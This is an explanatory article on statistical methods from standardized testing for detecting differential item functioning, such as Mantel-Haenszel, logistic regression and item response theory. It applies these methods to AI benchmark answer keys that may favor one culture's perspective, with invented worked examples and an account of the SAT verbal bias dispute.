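# Detecting group-biased items in AI benchmarks with methods from standardized testing

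## Test items, answer keys and group differences

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of giving the answer counted as correct. To find questions that may be unfair to a group, testing organizations measure DIF and have panels of reviewers read the questions. AI benchmarks, the question sets that developers use to compare language models, also have official answers that somebody chose. If those answers favor the view of one culture or school of thought, models whose answers reflect that view will rank higher than they should. Researchers have only recently begun to apply these testing methods to benchmarks.

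### From an answer key to a ranking

The basic unit of a test is the item. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body for testing specialists, defines an item as a question, exercise or task for which the test taker selects an answer, constructs one or performs something. The key is the answer scored as correct. The construct is the concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure, such as knowledge of anatomy or skill in algebra. Whether a key is good depends on the construct. A key that accepts "color" and rejects "colour" is justified in a test of American spelling, but not in a test of English spelling in general.

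The usual way to score a benchmark is to give 1 to each answer that matches the key and 0 to any other, then average over all items. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe and criticize this procedure in *Position*. A model that matches the key on 870 of 1,000 items scores 87%, and models are ranked by this score. Every item counts equally, whether it is hard or easy, sound or faulty.

Published leaderboards often average scores a second time, across benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes how nine evaluations are combined into version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index. One of them, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 open-answer questions. A language model compares each response with the answer key for that question. The HLE-Diamond score is the share correct on the first attempt, and it makes up 10% of the index. A single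 key can therefore change a model's score by 0.1 points on HLE-Diamond and 0.01 points on the index. Thirty keys that all favored one of two otherwise equal models could separate them by 3 points on HLE-Diamond and 0.3 points on the index.

Some evaluations have no single right answer to compare with. In AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks from projects that industry experts built, language models determine part of the grade by checking the submitted files against pass/fail criteria. These criteria serve as the answer key and can reflect the preferences of the people who wrote them, just as a key can.

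### Who writes the keys

Many answer keys come from examination boards, usually indirectly. MMLU, for years the standard test of a model's general knowledge, contains 15,908 questions that students collected from free online sources. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), these included practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, and questions for undergraduate courses. A Chinese counterpart, *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (2023), draws 11,900 questions from sources such as China's college entrance examination and its national legal qualification exam. One of its sample items concerns the first-choice treatment for a first acute attack of a herniated lumbar disc, and the options include three weeks of strict bed rest and a steroid injection. Which treatment counts as "first choice" depends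 partly on clinical convention, and whoever writes the key has to settle on one.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) built another medical benchmark, using questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It also assembled textbooks from which a system could work out the answers, and this took two separate collections. The American and Taiwanese questions share 18 English textbooks, because Taiwanese medical students prepare from the same books as Americans. The mainland questions have 33 Chinese textbooks, the official ones for that exam. Most of the medicine is presumably the same in both collections, but each set of answer keys is correct relative to a particular body of teaching.

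Elsewhere researchers write the items themselves, hire specialists or pay online workers. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and marked the answers in SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and made mistakes. Zhuang and colleagues point to an item about why demand for rentals fell, on which weaker models tended to do better than stronger ones. They attribute this to annotation error. A wrong key like this penalizes every competent model, whereas a key that leans toward one group's view penalizes only the models that answer from another view.

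Bias in a benchmark therefore matters for every model on the leaderboard. *DLAMA* (2023), a study of benchmarks for factual knowledge, notes that a good model and a model that merely shares the benchmark's bias will both do well, so their scores don't distinguish them.

The number of items open to this suspicion is harder to establish. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, fifty from each of 57 subjects, and marked those that need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. By majority vote, 28% did. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were for Western culture, and nearly three quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States. The 28% measures what MMLU covers and doesn't show how many of its keys are skewed, because a question on US history needs American knowledge but can still have a sound key. *MuBench*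 (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, similarly concedes that the Western-centered content of its English sources may not stop a model from answering, although the model is expected to answer from a Western background.

Singh and colleagues also found that the ranking of 14 models changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the rest. Compared with the ranking on the whole annotated sample, the sensitive subset produced an average of 5.7 rank changes and 7.3 position shifts per language, totaled over all the models, while the other questions produced 3.4 and 3.7. Some of that difference is unrelated to culture. The sensitive subset is much smaller, so its ranking varies more by chance. Also, 56% of its questions come from the humanities, compared with 23% of the full sample, so a model that is weak in philosophy and strong in physics would rank lower on it regardless of the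 answer keys.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives better-controlled evidence that rankings depend on the choice of items. Zheng and Yang rescored models on the half of each benchmark where model families such as Llama and Qwen differed least after adjusting for ability. The overall order barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, between 31% and 47% of pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% for random subsets of the same size. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the effect was no larger than chance. A modest number of answer keys that lean toward one group would therefore be unlikely to lift a poor model to the top, but could easily change which of two close rivals ranks higher.

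### Impact, differential item functioning and bias

Suppose 82% of one group and 66% of another answer an item correctly. Many testing specialists call this 16-point gap "impact", meaning the difference between groups in the share who answer correctly, without comparing people of equal ability. The gap alone is not evidence that the item is biased.

Analysts call the comparison group the reference group, and the group whose possible disadvantage or advantage they are studying the focal group. Let high scorers on the whole test answer item A correctly 90% of the time and low scorers 50% of the time, in both groups alike. High scorers make up 80% of the reference group and 40% of the focal group. The pass rates are then

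- reference group: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 50% = 82%
- focal group: 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 50% = 66%

The whole 16-point difference comes from the groups' different mixes of high and low scorers. When the analyst compares high scorers with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers, the difference between the groups is zero, so item A has no DIF. This step is called matching, and the score used to match is the matching variable. It is usually the total test score, though some methods instead use an estimate of ability from a statistical model. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) describe the principle as the need to "compare the comparable".

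An item can also show no impact even though people of equal standing perform differently on it. For example, the same two groups might take an item B that 96% of high scorers and 56% of low scorers in the focal group answer correctly, compared with 80% and 40% in the reference group, a difference of 16 points at each level. Overall, 72% of each group answers correctly, so there is no impact.

| Item | Group | High scorers correct | Low scorers correct | High scorers' share of the group | Whole group correct |
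|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reference | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| A | Focal | 90% | 50% | 40% | 66% |
| B | Reference | 80% | 40% | 80% | 72% |
| B | Focal | 96% | 56% | 40% | 72% |

Screening items by the raw gap, as one US legal settlement over a licensing exam required, would remove item A and keep item B. The DIF in item B is uniform, with the same size and direction at every ability level. In non-uniform DIF, the difference changes with ability and may reverse, so that an item favors one group among weak test takers and the other among strong ones.

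Both patterns appear in *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for biology educators. Its real data come from a 20-item test on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. Men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92, a statistically significant gap, but three DIF methods flagged no items. The tutorial concludes that the test is fair and the gap is a true difference in understanding. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support, because the sample had only 246 men and 405 women, and the tutorial recommends 500 per group for the most demanding of the three methods. Its second data set simulates 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose total scores have the same distribution. Two of the 20 items still have DIF, one uniform and one non-uniform, and all three methods found both.

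Researchers disagree about what "impact" means. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?*, reserve it for a true group difference in the measured scores. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, applies it to DIF that arises because the groups actually differ in the ability that the item measures. Zumbo also recounts that specialists first spoke of "item bias" and adopted the more neutral "DIF" in a heated political climate. With the new term, they could report a statistical difference without calling the item unfair.

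An item is biased if it has DIF, the cause of the DIF is irrelevant to the construct, and keeping the item would therefore misrepresent a group. On a Czech admission test for medical schools, women did better than equally able men on an item about childhood illnesses. Reviewers attributed this to Czech women spending more time with children. *Checking Equity* reports that the faculty kept the item because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. By contrast, a student who is still learning English may know "tip" only as the end of an object, and so fail a mathematics item on calculating a waiter's tip despite being able to work out a percentage. DIF from that source would be bias, because restaurant customs are not part of arithmetic.

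Finding the cause of DIF is often harder than detecting it. Zumbo quotes an account of test developers at the Educational Testing Service, a large US testing organization, who could not explain why "some perfectly reasonable items have large DIF values". People are also not randomly assigned to the groups, so a difference between groups may stem from schooling, income or anything else that goes along with membership. Interviews can help identify the cause. In a Massachusetts study that *Checking Equity* summarizes, researchers tested six science items that experts had picked out and found DIF in five. Children from poorer households and children learning English were more likely to miss those items, even when they had shown in interviews that they understood the science. Missing an item despite understanding the science is much stronger evidence of bias than the DIF statistic alone.

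Writers on AI do not always distinguish DIF from item bias. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes an item with DIF as one that carries "group-specific bias or ambiguity", which makes bias or ambiguity part of the definition. Zheng and Yang are more careful and state that a large value of their DIF measure does not establish unfairness. The Czech item supports their view. So does the course tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, which calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias.

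### Applying the distinction to benchmark keys

The fault at issue in a benchmark is a perspective-favoring key, which counts a group's convention, belief or value as correct where the construct gives no reason to prefer it. Whether MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions have this fault depends on the construct. Singh and colleagues note that the instructions specify "moral standards in the US". The items may be entirely fair as a test of knowledge about American moral opinion, but using them to test moral judgment in general favors American opinion and needs a justification. The Czech faculty could settle their case by considering what doctors must know, whereas a benchmark for "language understanding" across 57 subjects has no comparably definite purpose.

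Groups are also harder to choose for benchmarks, because the respondents are usually language models. An analyst can compare families of models, compare versions of a benchmark in different languages, or recruit people from different backgrounds to answer the items. The choice limits what the statistics can detect. If all the models in a sample have learned the same Western convention from their training text, their answers will all match a key that favors it, and the item will show no DIF.

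Reviewers who read the items might catch such a key, but their judgments can differ from the statistical results. In another case from *Checking Equity*, a 78-item science test for fifth graders in Utah, experts suspected that one item favored girls. The DIF analysis flagged nine items, but not that one.

Can DIF statistics and review panels find the benchmark items whose keys favor a perspective? And when they flag an item, what further evidence would justify concluding that its key is at fault?

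## The Mantel-Haenszel method of comparing people with equal scores

In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way to compare disease rates in people with and without some exposure while holding a third factor, such as age, constant. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied the calculation to test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. Group membership replaced the exposure, a correct answer replaced the disease, and the test score replaced age. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) adopted the method, and other US testing organizations have borrowed the statistic and the ETS rules for interpreting it.

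### From score strata to one odds ratio

The analyst first sorts all respondents into strata of people with equal or nearly equal test scores. Within each stratum, the analyst counts how many people in each group answered the item correctly.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | A | B |
| Focal group | C | D |

The reference group's odds of a correct answer are A/B and the focal group's are C/D. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio, A·D / B·C. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups did equally well in that stratum, and a ratio above 1 means that the reference group did better. To get a single figure for the item, Mantel and Haenszel sum over the strata, with N as the number of people in each:

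α = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)

This common odds ratio is a weighted average of the separate ones, and strata with many people from both groups count most.

Here is an invented item with three strata and 100 people per group in each.

| Stratum | Reference correct | Focal correct | Odds ratio | A·D/N | B·C/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 30 | 20 | 1.71 | 12.000 | 7.000 |
| Middle scores | 60 | 45 | 1.83 | 16.500 | 9.000 |
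| High scores | 85 | 75 | 1.89 | 10.625 | 5.625 |
| Sum | | | | 39.125 | 21.625 |

So α = 39.125 / 21.625 ≈ 1.81. Among people with equal scores, the reference group's odds of giving the keyed answer are 81% higher. The gaps at the three score levels are 10, 15 and 10 percentage points.

A chi-square test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. In the low stratum 50 of the 200 people answered correctly, so if the groups performed alike the reference group should have about 25 of those correct answers. The expected numbers for the other strata are 52.5 and 80, which makes 157.5 in all. The reference group actually had 175. The formula is

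χ² = (|ΣA − ΣE(A)| − 0.5)² / ΣVar(A)

where E(A) is the expected count and Var(A) = (A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D) / [N²(N−1)]. The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts move in whole numbers. The three variances add up to 29.99, so χ² = 17² / 29.99 ≈ 9.6. The 5% threshold with one degree of freedom is 3.84. If the item had no DIF, a value as high as 9.6 would turn up about twice in a thousand tries.

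### The ETS categories

ETS converts α to the scale on which it reports item difficulty:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln α

The minus sign makes negative values mean that the item is harder for the focal group. For the invented item, D-DIF ≈ −1.39. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules by which ETS then sorts items:

- Category A: D-DIF is not significantly different from zero, or its absolute value is below 1.0.
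- Category C: the absolute value is at least 1.5 and is also significantly greater than 1.0.
- Category B: everything else.

The invented item belongs in category B. Its effect size of 1.39 is too large and too clearly different from zero for category A, but too small for category C. Focal-group members find the item moderately harder than reference-group members with the same scores, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The category doesn't show why they find it harder.

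If half of the reference group in some stratum answers an item correctly, the boundary at a D-DIF of −1.0 corresponds to about 40% of the focal group answering correctly, and the boundary at −1.5 to about 35%. An item can therefore be in category A even if the two groups' pass rates differ by nearly ten percentage points among people with equal scores.

When assembling a test, ETS developers take category A items first. If they run short, they may use category B items, preferring those with smaller values. To use a category C item, they must give a written reason, get a second reviewer to agree that the test needs it, and justify why the difference is not unfair. When ETS can compute DIF only after people have taken the test, outside reviewers and reviewers who had no part in writing it examine every category C item. ETS drops any item they judge possibly unfair before it reports scores.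 ETS also uses DIF results to guide question writers. For example, questions on military matters tend to be harder for women than for men with equal scores, so ETS keeps such questions out of general skills tests, though an American history test still has to include questions about wars.

Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. This is partly because an item whose true value is exactly 1.5 will get an estimate below 1.5 about half the time, however many people take the test, and each time it will not be placed in category C.

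### How many people, and matched on what

The same pass rates can put an item in a different category when the sample is smaller. If the invented item had 20 people per group in each stratum instead of 100, with every percentage unchanged, D-DIF would still be −1.39, but χ² would fall from 9.6 to about 1.5 and the item would move to category A. A category A label from a small sample may only mean that the analyst had too little data.

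Published minimum sample sizes cluster around 200 people per group. *Beyond the Score* (2026) describes the procedure of the American Board of Emergency Medicine, which uses the Mantel-Haenszel method with the ETS categories and cites a recommended minimum of 200 in each group. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* (2010) suggests 200 per group for logistic regression, a related method, but notes that there is no established guideline. For smaller groups, *DIF Detection With Small Samples* (Yu, Moses and colleagues, 2008) proposes smoothing the score distributions before computing the statistic. Zwick thought that ETS could probably lower its own minimums if it first improved its flagging rules, and that combining data from several test administrations would let it analyze more tests.

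Two hundred is a small sample. Even with 300 people per group, the invented item's D-DIF has a standard error of about 0.44. An item with that standard error needs a D-DIF of roughly 1.7 to be significantly greater than 1.0 in a one-sided 5% test, as category C requires.

Testing many items produces false alarms. On a 1,000-item benchmark with no DIF at all, a 5% significance test would flag about 50 items. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, notes that when only about 5% of the items on a real exam are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. A stricter threshold removes some of these false flags but also misses items that really have DIF. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which adjusts the significance threshold to limit the expected share of flags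 that are false.

The analyst also has to decide which score to match on. ETS practice is to use the total score, including the item under study, rather than the rest score, which is the total on all the other items. The reason is clearest in the Rasch model, where the log odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. If someone gets exactly one item right on a two-item test, the chance that it was the first depends only on the two difficulties, because ability cancels out. Members of both groups with a total of 1 should therefore do equally well on the first item if it has no DIF. The rest score in this example is just the score on the second item. Among people who got the second item right, those from the group with higher average ability are still abler on average, so they do better on the first item too, and it appears to have DIF even when it has none.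 The distortion is much smaller on a long test.

Other items with DIF can also distort the matching score. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes items with high DIF values from the score, and matches people again on the remaining items. Zwick found that this refinement improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can reduce it when DIF in the two directions balances. She recommends refinement when the pattern is unknown in advance.

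Even a clean total score matches people only on what most of the test measures. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few geometry questions. People with equal totals are roughly equal in algebra, but the geometry questions may show DIF merely because the groups differ in geometry. A benchmark that combines scores in law, medicine and physics is far more likely to have this problem.

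Strata can be thin, with one for each possible score, or thick, with neighboring scores pooled. Thin strata match people most closely, but many may hold only a handful of people, and a stratum with members of just one group adds nothing to either sum. Thick strata use more of the data but match people less closely. Allen and Donoghue (1992) compared the two approaches in a simulation. The thickest possible matching puts everybody in a single stratum. Item A in the previous section had no DIF after matching, but in a single stratum its odds ratio is 2.35 and its D-DIF is −2.0, large enough for category C in a big sample.

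### The standardization index

An odds ratio is hard to translate into points on a test. Neil Dorans and Edward Kulick developed an alternative at ETS in the 1980s that stays in percentages. In each stratum it subtracts the reference group's proportion correct from the focal group's, and it averages the differences using the focal group's own score distribution as weights:

STD P-DIF = Σ w·(P_focal − P_reference)

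Here w is the share of the focal group in the stratum. The index is the gap between how the focal group did and how it would have done if its members had performed like reference-group members with the same scores. In the invented item, each stratum holds a third of the focal group, so the index is (−0.10 − 0.15 − 0.10) / 3 ≈ −0.117, or about −12 percentage points.

A value within 0.05 of zero is usually considered negligible, one between 0.05 and 0.10 is worth inspecting, and one beyond 0.10 is worth examining carefully. Dorans (2010) notes in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* that ten items at 0.10 change a person's expected raw score by one point.

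ETS uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Analysts can also apply the standardization index to each wrong option and to blank answers. This is probably the index's most useful feature for anyone who suspects that an answer key is wrong. If focal-group members at every score level disproportionately choose one particular option that the key marks wrong, that option may be the answer their textbooks or customs would supply. If their choices are spread across all the wrong options, the wording or subject matter is a more likely cause.

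### DIF that changes direction

Because the Mantel-Haenszel method averages across strata, it can miss an item that favors one group at low scores and the other at high scores. A second invented item again has 100 people per group in each stratum. In the low, middle and high strata, 20, 50 and 80 people in the reference group answer correctly, compared with 40, 50 and 60 in the focal group. The focal group is therefore 20 points ahead among low scorers and 20 points behind among high scorers. The odds ratios are 0.375, 1 and 2.67, but Σ(A·D/N) and Σ(B·C/N) both equal 34.5. So α is 1, D-DIF and the standardization index are both 0, and the item falls in category A.

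Swaminathan and Rogers proposed logistic regression for this problem in 1990. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer from the matching score X and from group membership G, which is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The analyst fits three models, each containing the one before:

1. log odds = β0 + β1X
2. log odds = β0 + β1X + β2G
3. log odds = β0 + β1X + β2G + β3XG

If model 2 fits significantly better than model 1, the item has uniform DIF, because β2 shifts the focal group's curve up or down by the same amount at every score. If model 3 fits better than model 2, the DIF is non-uniform, because β3 gives the focal group's curve a different slope. Analysts can also compare model 3 with model 1 to test for both kinds of DIF at once.

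For the reversing item, with the strata coded −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.39 in the reference group and 0.41 in the focal group. Adding β2 does not improve the fit. Adding β3 gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 19.3, against a 5% threshold of 3.84. An analyst who prefers two-by-two tables can instead test whether the odds ratio rises or falls across the strata. Penfield (2003) combined this trend test with the Mantel-Haenszel test and found in simulations that together they detected DIF well without too many false alarms.

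An answer key that follows one school of thought could plausibly produce a milder version of this pattern. Weak respondents mostly guess, so the two groups differ little at low scores. The best-informed members of the focal group lose the point because they know their own school's answer and give it.

In large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so analysts also measure how much the group terms add to the model's R², which measures how well the model accounts for the answers. Two common sets of cutoffs differ widely. In 1997, Zumbo and Thomas proposed calling an increase below 0.13 negligible and one above 0.26 large. In 2001, Jodoin and Gierl put the same boundaries at 0.035 and 0.070. The results below for the two invented items use Nagelkerke's version of R².

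| Measure | First item (focal group behind throughout) | Second item (direction reverses) |
|---|---|---|
| MH D-DIF | −1.39, category B | 0, category A |
| Standardization index | −0.117, careful examination | 0, negligible |
| Increase in R² | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Jodoin and Gierl's cutoffs | Negligible | Moderate |
| Zumbo and Thomas's cutoffs | Negligible | Negligible |

Both items have a statistically significant group effect in the regression. Whether either counts as a problem depends on which effect size the analyst picked, and a careful audit would make that choice before looking at the results.

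### The dispute over the SAT

Choices of this kind were central to a long dispute over the verbal section of the SAT, the US college admission test. In 2003 Roy Freedle of ETS argued in the *Harvard Educational Review* that the test was culturally and statistically biased. Using a variant of standardization, he found that Black test takers did slightly worse on easy questions than white test takers with equal scores, and slightly better on hard ones. He argued that this was because easy questions rely on everyday words, which communities use differently, while hard ones rely on rarer words that students learn mainly in school. He proposed giving Black test takers a second score, the R-score, based on the harder half of the questions.

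Dorans, also from ETS, objected mainly to how Freedle treated people who leave a question blank. Freedle had divided the number of correct answers by the number of people who attempted the question, whereas the standard index divides by everyone who received it. Dorans illustrates the effect with two groups that have equal scores and no DIF. In both, 80% get an early question right and 40% get a late one right. Everyone in the first group attempts both questions, but half of the second group never answers the late one. Dividing by attempts doubles the second group's rate on the late question from 40% to 80%, so its average over the two questions becomes 80%, while the first group's stays at 60%. When Dorans counted the people who left questions blank, the large effects that Freedle had used to justify the R-score shrank considerably.

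The R-score also had a practical weakness, because a test of hard questions measures only the strongest candidates well. For Black test takers, Dorans reports a reliability of 0.83 for the harder half of the verbal test and 0.89 for the easier half. In *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, Dorans and Zeller (2004) added DIF analyses whose results disagreed with Freedle's.

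Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated Freedle's analysis on newer data, tried to address the technical criticisms, and concluded that verbal items do function differently for Black and white test takers. Wake Forest University's *New Research Finds Racial Bias in SAT* quotes them as saying the finding applies only to the verbal test and to African Americans. According to Dorans, their samples consisted of Californians whose best language was English, with about 700 Black test takers for the 1994 tests and 900 for the 1999 tests. He also points out that they counted four test editions when there were two, each given in two section orders. Their strongest and weakest correlations between DIF and difficulty came from the same 1999 questions.

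Dorans then analyzed that 1999 edition with nationwide data on 227,931 white and 28,753 Black test takers. A negative correlation means that Black test takers did relatively worse on the easier questions.

| Data for the 1999 edition | Difficulty measured among | Correlation of DIF with proportion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Santelices and Wilson, one section order | All test takers | −0.41 |
| Santelices and Wilson, the other order | All test takers | −0.14 |
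| Dorans, nationwide | All test takers | −0.29 |
| Dorans, nationwide | Black test takers | −0.18 |

Dorans calls a correlation of −0.18 the most pertinent figure and compares it with the −0.41 that Santelices and Wilson emphasized. But they measured difficulty among all test takers, and the comparable figure in his data is −0.29, about midway between their two results. Their small samples made the correlation unstable, as Dorans says, but did not create it. For the 1994 edition, he reports only the correlation that uses difficulty among Black test takers, which is −0.02.

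He never denied the correlation, which ETS researchers had documented in 1989. He argues that we should expect some correlation, partly because hard questions are less reliable for lower-scoring groups, so Black test takers would do worse on them than their total scores predict. But the data show that they do better.

Dorans has the better case on the size of the DIF in single items. Across the 78 questions of the 1999 edition, the standardization index ranged from −0.09 to 0.06, so no question passed the 0.10 mark. Santelices and Wilson had described values beyond that mark as "considered serious", while Dorans and Holland had written only "more unusual". Across all six 1999 forms, 452 of 468 verbal questions were in category A, 15 were in category B, and one, which favored Black test takers, was in category C. These questions had already passed DIF screening, which partly explains why so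 few were in categories B and C.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about which quantity matters. Dorans holds that only the size of an item's DIF matters, and asks whether a positive correlation would have made the test biased in favor of Black test takers. Freedle, and later Santelices and Wilson, looked for a pattern across many items, each with a difference too small for an item screen to catch, and both views can be right about the same 78 questions. The statistics don't test Freedle's explanation about everyday words, which would require evidence of how test takers read the questions.

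## Comparing item curves with item response theory

The Mantel-Haenszel method treats people with the same test score as equally able. Analysts who use item response theory (IRT) instead estimate ability, which they cannot observe directly, from the pattern of answers. They describe each item with a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. An item has DIF if its curve differs between the two groups.

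### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The usual symbol for ability is θ (theta). The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts normally set one group's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Someone at θ = 1 is then one standard deviation above that group's average.

In the one-parameter model, items differ only in difficulty, b. The chance of a correct answer is

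P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − b)])

This gives an S-shaped curve that starts near 0% for very weak respondents, passes 50% where θ equals b, and approaches 100% for very strong ones. A harder item has the same curve further to the right. The log odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty, so this is the Rasch model from the previous section.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how steep the curve is:

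P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

A person whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if a = 0.5, 73% if a = 1 and 82% if a = 1.5. The steeper an item's curve, the better the item separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. Responses to an item with a flat curve provide little information about anyone's ability.

Respondents who know nothing still get some multiple-choice questions right. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing parameter, c:

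P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The curve now levels off at c on the left instead of falling to zero. With four equally tempting options, c is about 0.25, and a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, halfway between 25% and 100%.

Software estimates these parameters by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. The standard models assume that a single ability accounts for the answers. They also assume that, among people of the same ability, those who get one item right are no more likely to get another right.

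### How the curves of two groups can differ

Suppose an item has discrimination a = 1 in both groups, no guessing, and a difficulty of 0 for the reference group and 0.8 for the focal group. At ability θ = 1, the reference group's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp[−1]), or about 0.73, and the focal group's is 1 / (1 + exp[−0.2]), or about 0.55.

| Ability θ | Reference group | Focal group | Gap in percentage points |
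|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 14.2% | 12.7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 31.0% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 55.0% | 18.1 |

A focal-group member needs 0.8 more units of ability to have the same chance of answering correctly as a reference-group member. This is uniform DIF, a shift in difficulty (b) with no change in discrimination (a). The gap in percentage points varies with ability, but the odds ratio is exp(0.8), about 2.23, at every ability level. On the ETS scale, the shift is −2.35 × 0.8 = −1.88, large enough for category C.

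In non-uniform DIF, the item's discrimination, a, differs between the groups. Suppose b = 0 for both groups, but a is 1 for the reference group and 0.5 for the focal group. At θ = −1, the focal group succeeds 37.8% of the time and the reference group 26.9%. The groups are level at θ = 0, and at θ = 1 the focal group succeeds less often, 62.2% of the time compared with 73.1%. When b differs as well, the curves may cross at an ability level that almost no one in either group has.

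None of these three models fits well if the answer key follows one school of thought and 40% of the best-informed people in the focal group follow another. The focal group's curve then levels off at 60%, however able its members are. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) describes a four-parameter model with such an upper limit, which statisticians introduced to allow for inattention. In the two-parameter model, the same pattern would probably appear as a lower a and a higher b. That result is a good reason to reread the item, though a confusing sentence that misleads strong readers could also produce it.

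### Lord's chi-square

Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at ETS, described a test that compares the item parameters directly. The analyst fits the model to each group separately, converts the two sets of estimates to a common scale, and divides the difference by its standard error. For difficulty alone,

z = (b_focal − b_reference) / √(SE²_focal + SE²_reference)

If both standard errors in the example are 0.15, then z = 0.8 / 0.212 ≈ 3.77. Squaring it gives a chi-square of 14.2, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

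To test a and b together, the analyst puts the two differences in a vector d and computes

χ² = d′(V_reference + V_focal)⁻¹d

where each V holds the variances of that group's estimates and the covariance between them. The covariance matters because errors in a and b tend to go together. With two parameters the threshold rises to 5.99. For each item the analyst reports the chi-square, its p-value and both groups' parameters.

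Draba (1977), in *The Identification and Interpretation of Item Bias*, used the one-parameter version to compare 900 girls and 900 boys in high school on a 66-item reading test. An item about an astronaut had a difficulty of 1.06 for girls and 0.45 for boys. The difference of 0.61 had a standard error of 0.133, so the test statistic was 4.6. Draba used a threshold of 2.4 because he was testing many items at once, and he considered a difference of half a unit conspicuous.

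The statistics are sound, but Draba's explanations are much weaker. When girls did better on an item about a wet sleeping bag, he suggested that boys were distracted by reading about a boy in trouble. When boys did better on another item that seemed to be about boys in trouble, he suggested that it showed them how to stay out of trouble. An explanation that can fit either result is little evidence of bias. *Identifying Item Bias* (Wright and Stone, 1999) recommends first sorting the items by whether they are expected to favor boys, favor girls or be neutral, so that the data can contradict the predictions. The analyst then plots one group's item difficulties against the other's and looks for items far from the line of equal difficulty.

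### The likelihood-ratio test

David Thissen, Lynne Steinberg and Howard Wainer compared whole models instead of separate estimates. The analyst fits two models to the answers of both groups at once. In the first, the item under study has the same parameters in both groups. In the second, it can have different ones. Both models let the groups differ in average ability and hold a set of anchor items equal across groups. The test statistic is

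G² = 2 × (log-likelihood of the second model − log-likelihood of the first)

Suppose the log-likelihood is −12,340.6 when the groups share a and b, −12,332.5 when only b can differ, and −12,332.1 when both can differ. Freeing b gives a G² of 16.2, well above 3.84, while also freeing a adds only 0.8. The analyst would report uniform DIF, along with both statistics and each group's estimated difficulty.

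The method needs at least one new model fit for every item studied, which takes a lot of computing on a long benchmark. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) illustrates a quicker version, which compares one Rasch model for everybody with separate models for each group. A significant result means at least one item differs between groups, but the analyst still has to find out which.

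### The area between the curves

Neither test gives the size of the DIF in a form that is easy to picture. *The Area Between Two Item Characteristic Curves* (Raju, 1988) gives exact formulas for the area between the groups' curves. When a is the same in both groups and there is no guessing (c = 0), the area equals the difference in difficulty. One curve is the other moved sideways, so in the worked example they are 0.8 apart horizontally at every height from 0 to 1, and the area is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With c = 0.25 in both groups, the curves span only the heights from 0.25 to 1, so the area is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

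If a differs, Raju distinguishes the signed area, in which regions favoring opposite groups cancel, from the unsigned area, in which they add up. The signed area is still the difference in b, multiplied by 1 − c. Without guessing, the unsigned area is

| (2(a₂ − a₁) / (a₁a₂)) × ln(1 + exp[a₁a₂(b₂ − b₁) / (a₂ − a₁)]) − (b₂ − b₁) |

where the subscripts mark the two groups. (Raju's own version also has a scaling constant, usually 1.7, next to each a.) For the crossing curves above, with b = 0 in both groups and a equal to 1 and 0.5, the signed area is 0 and the unsigned area is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. An analyst who reported only the signed area would miss the DIF entirely.

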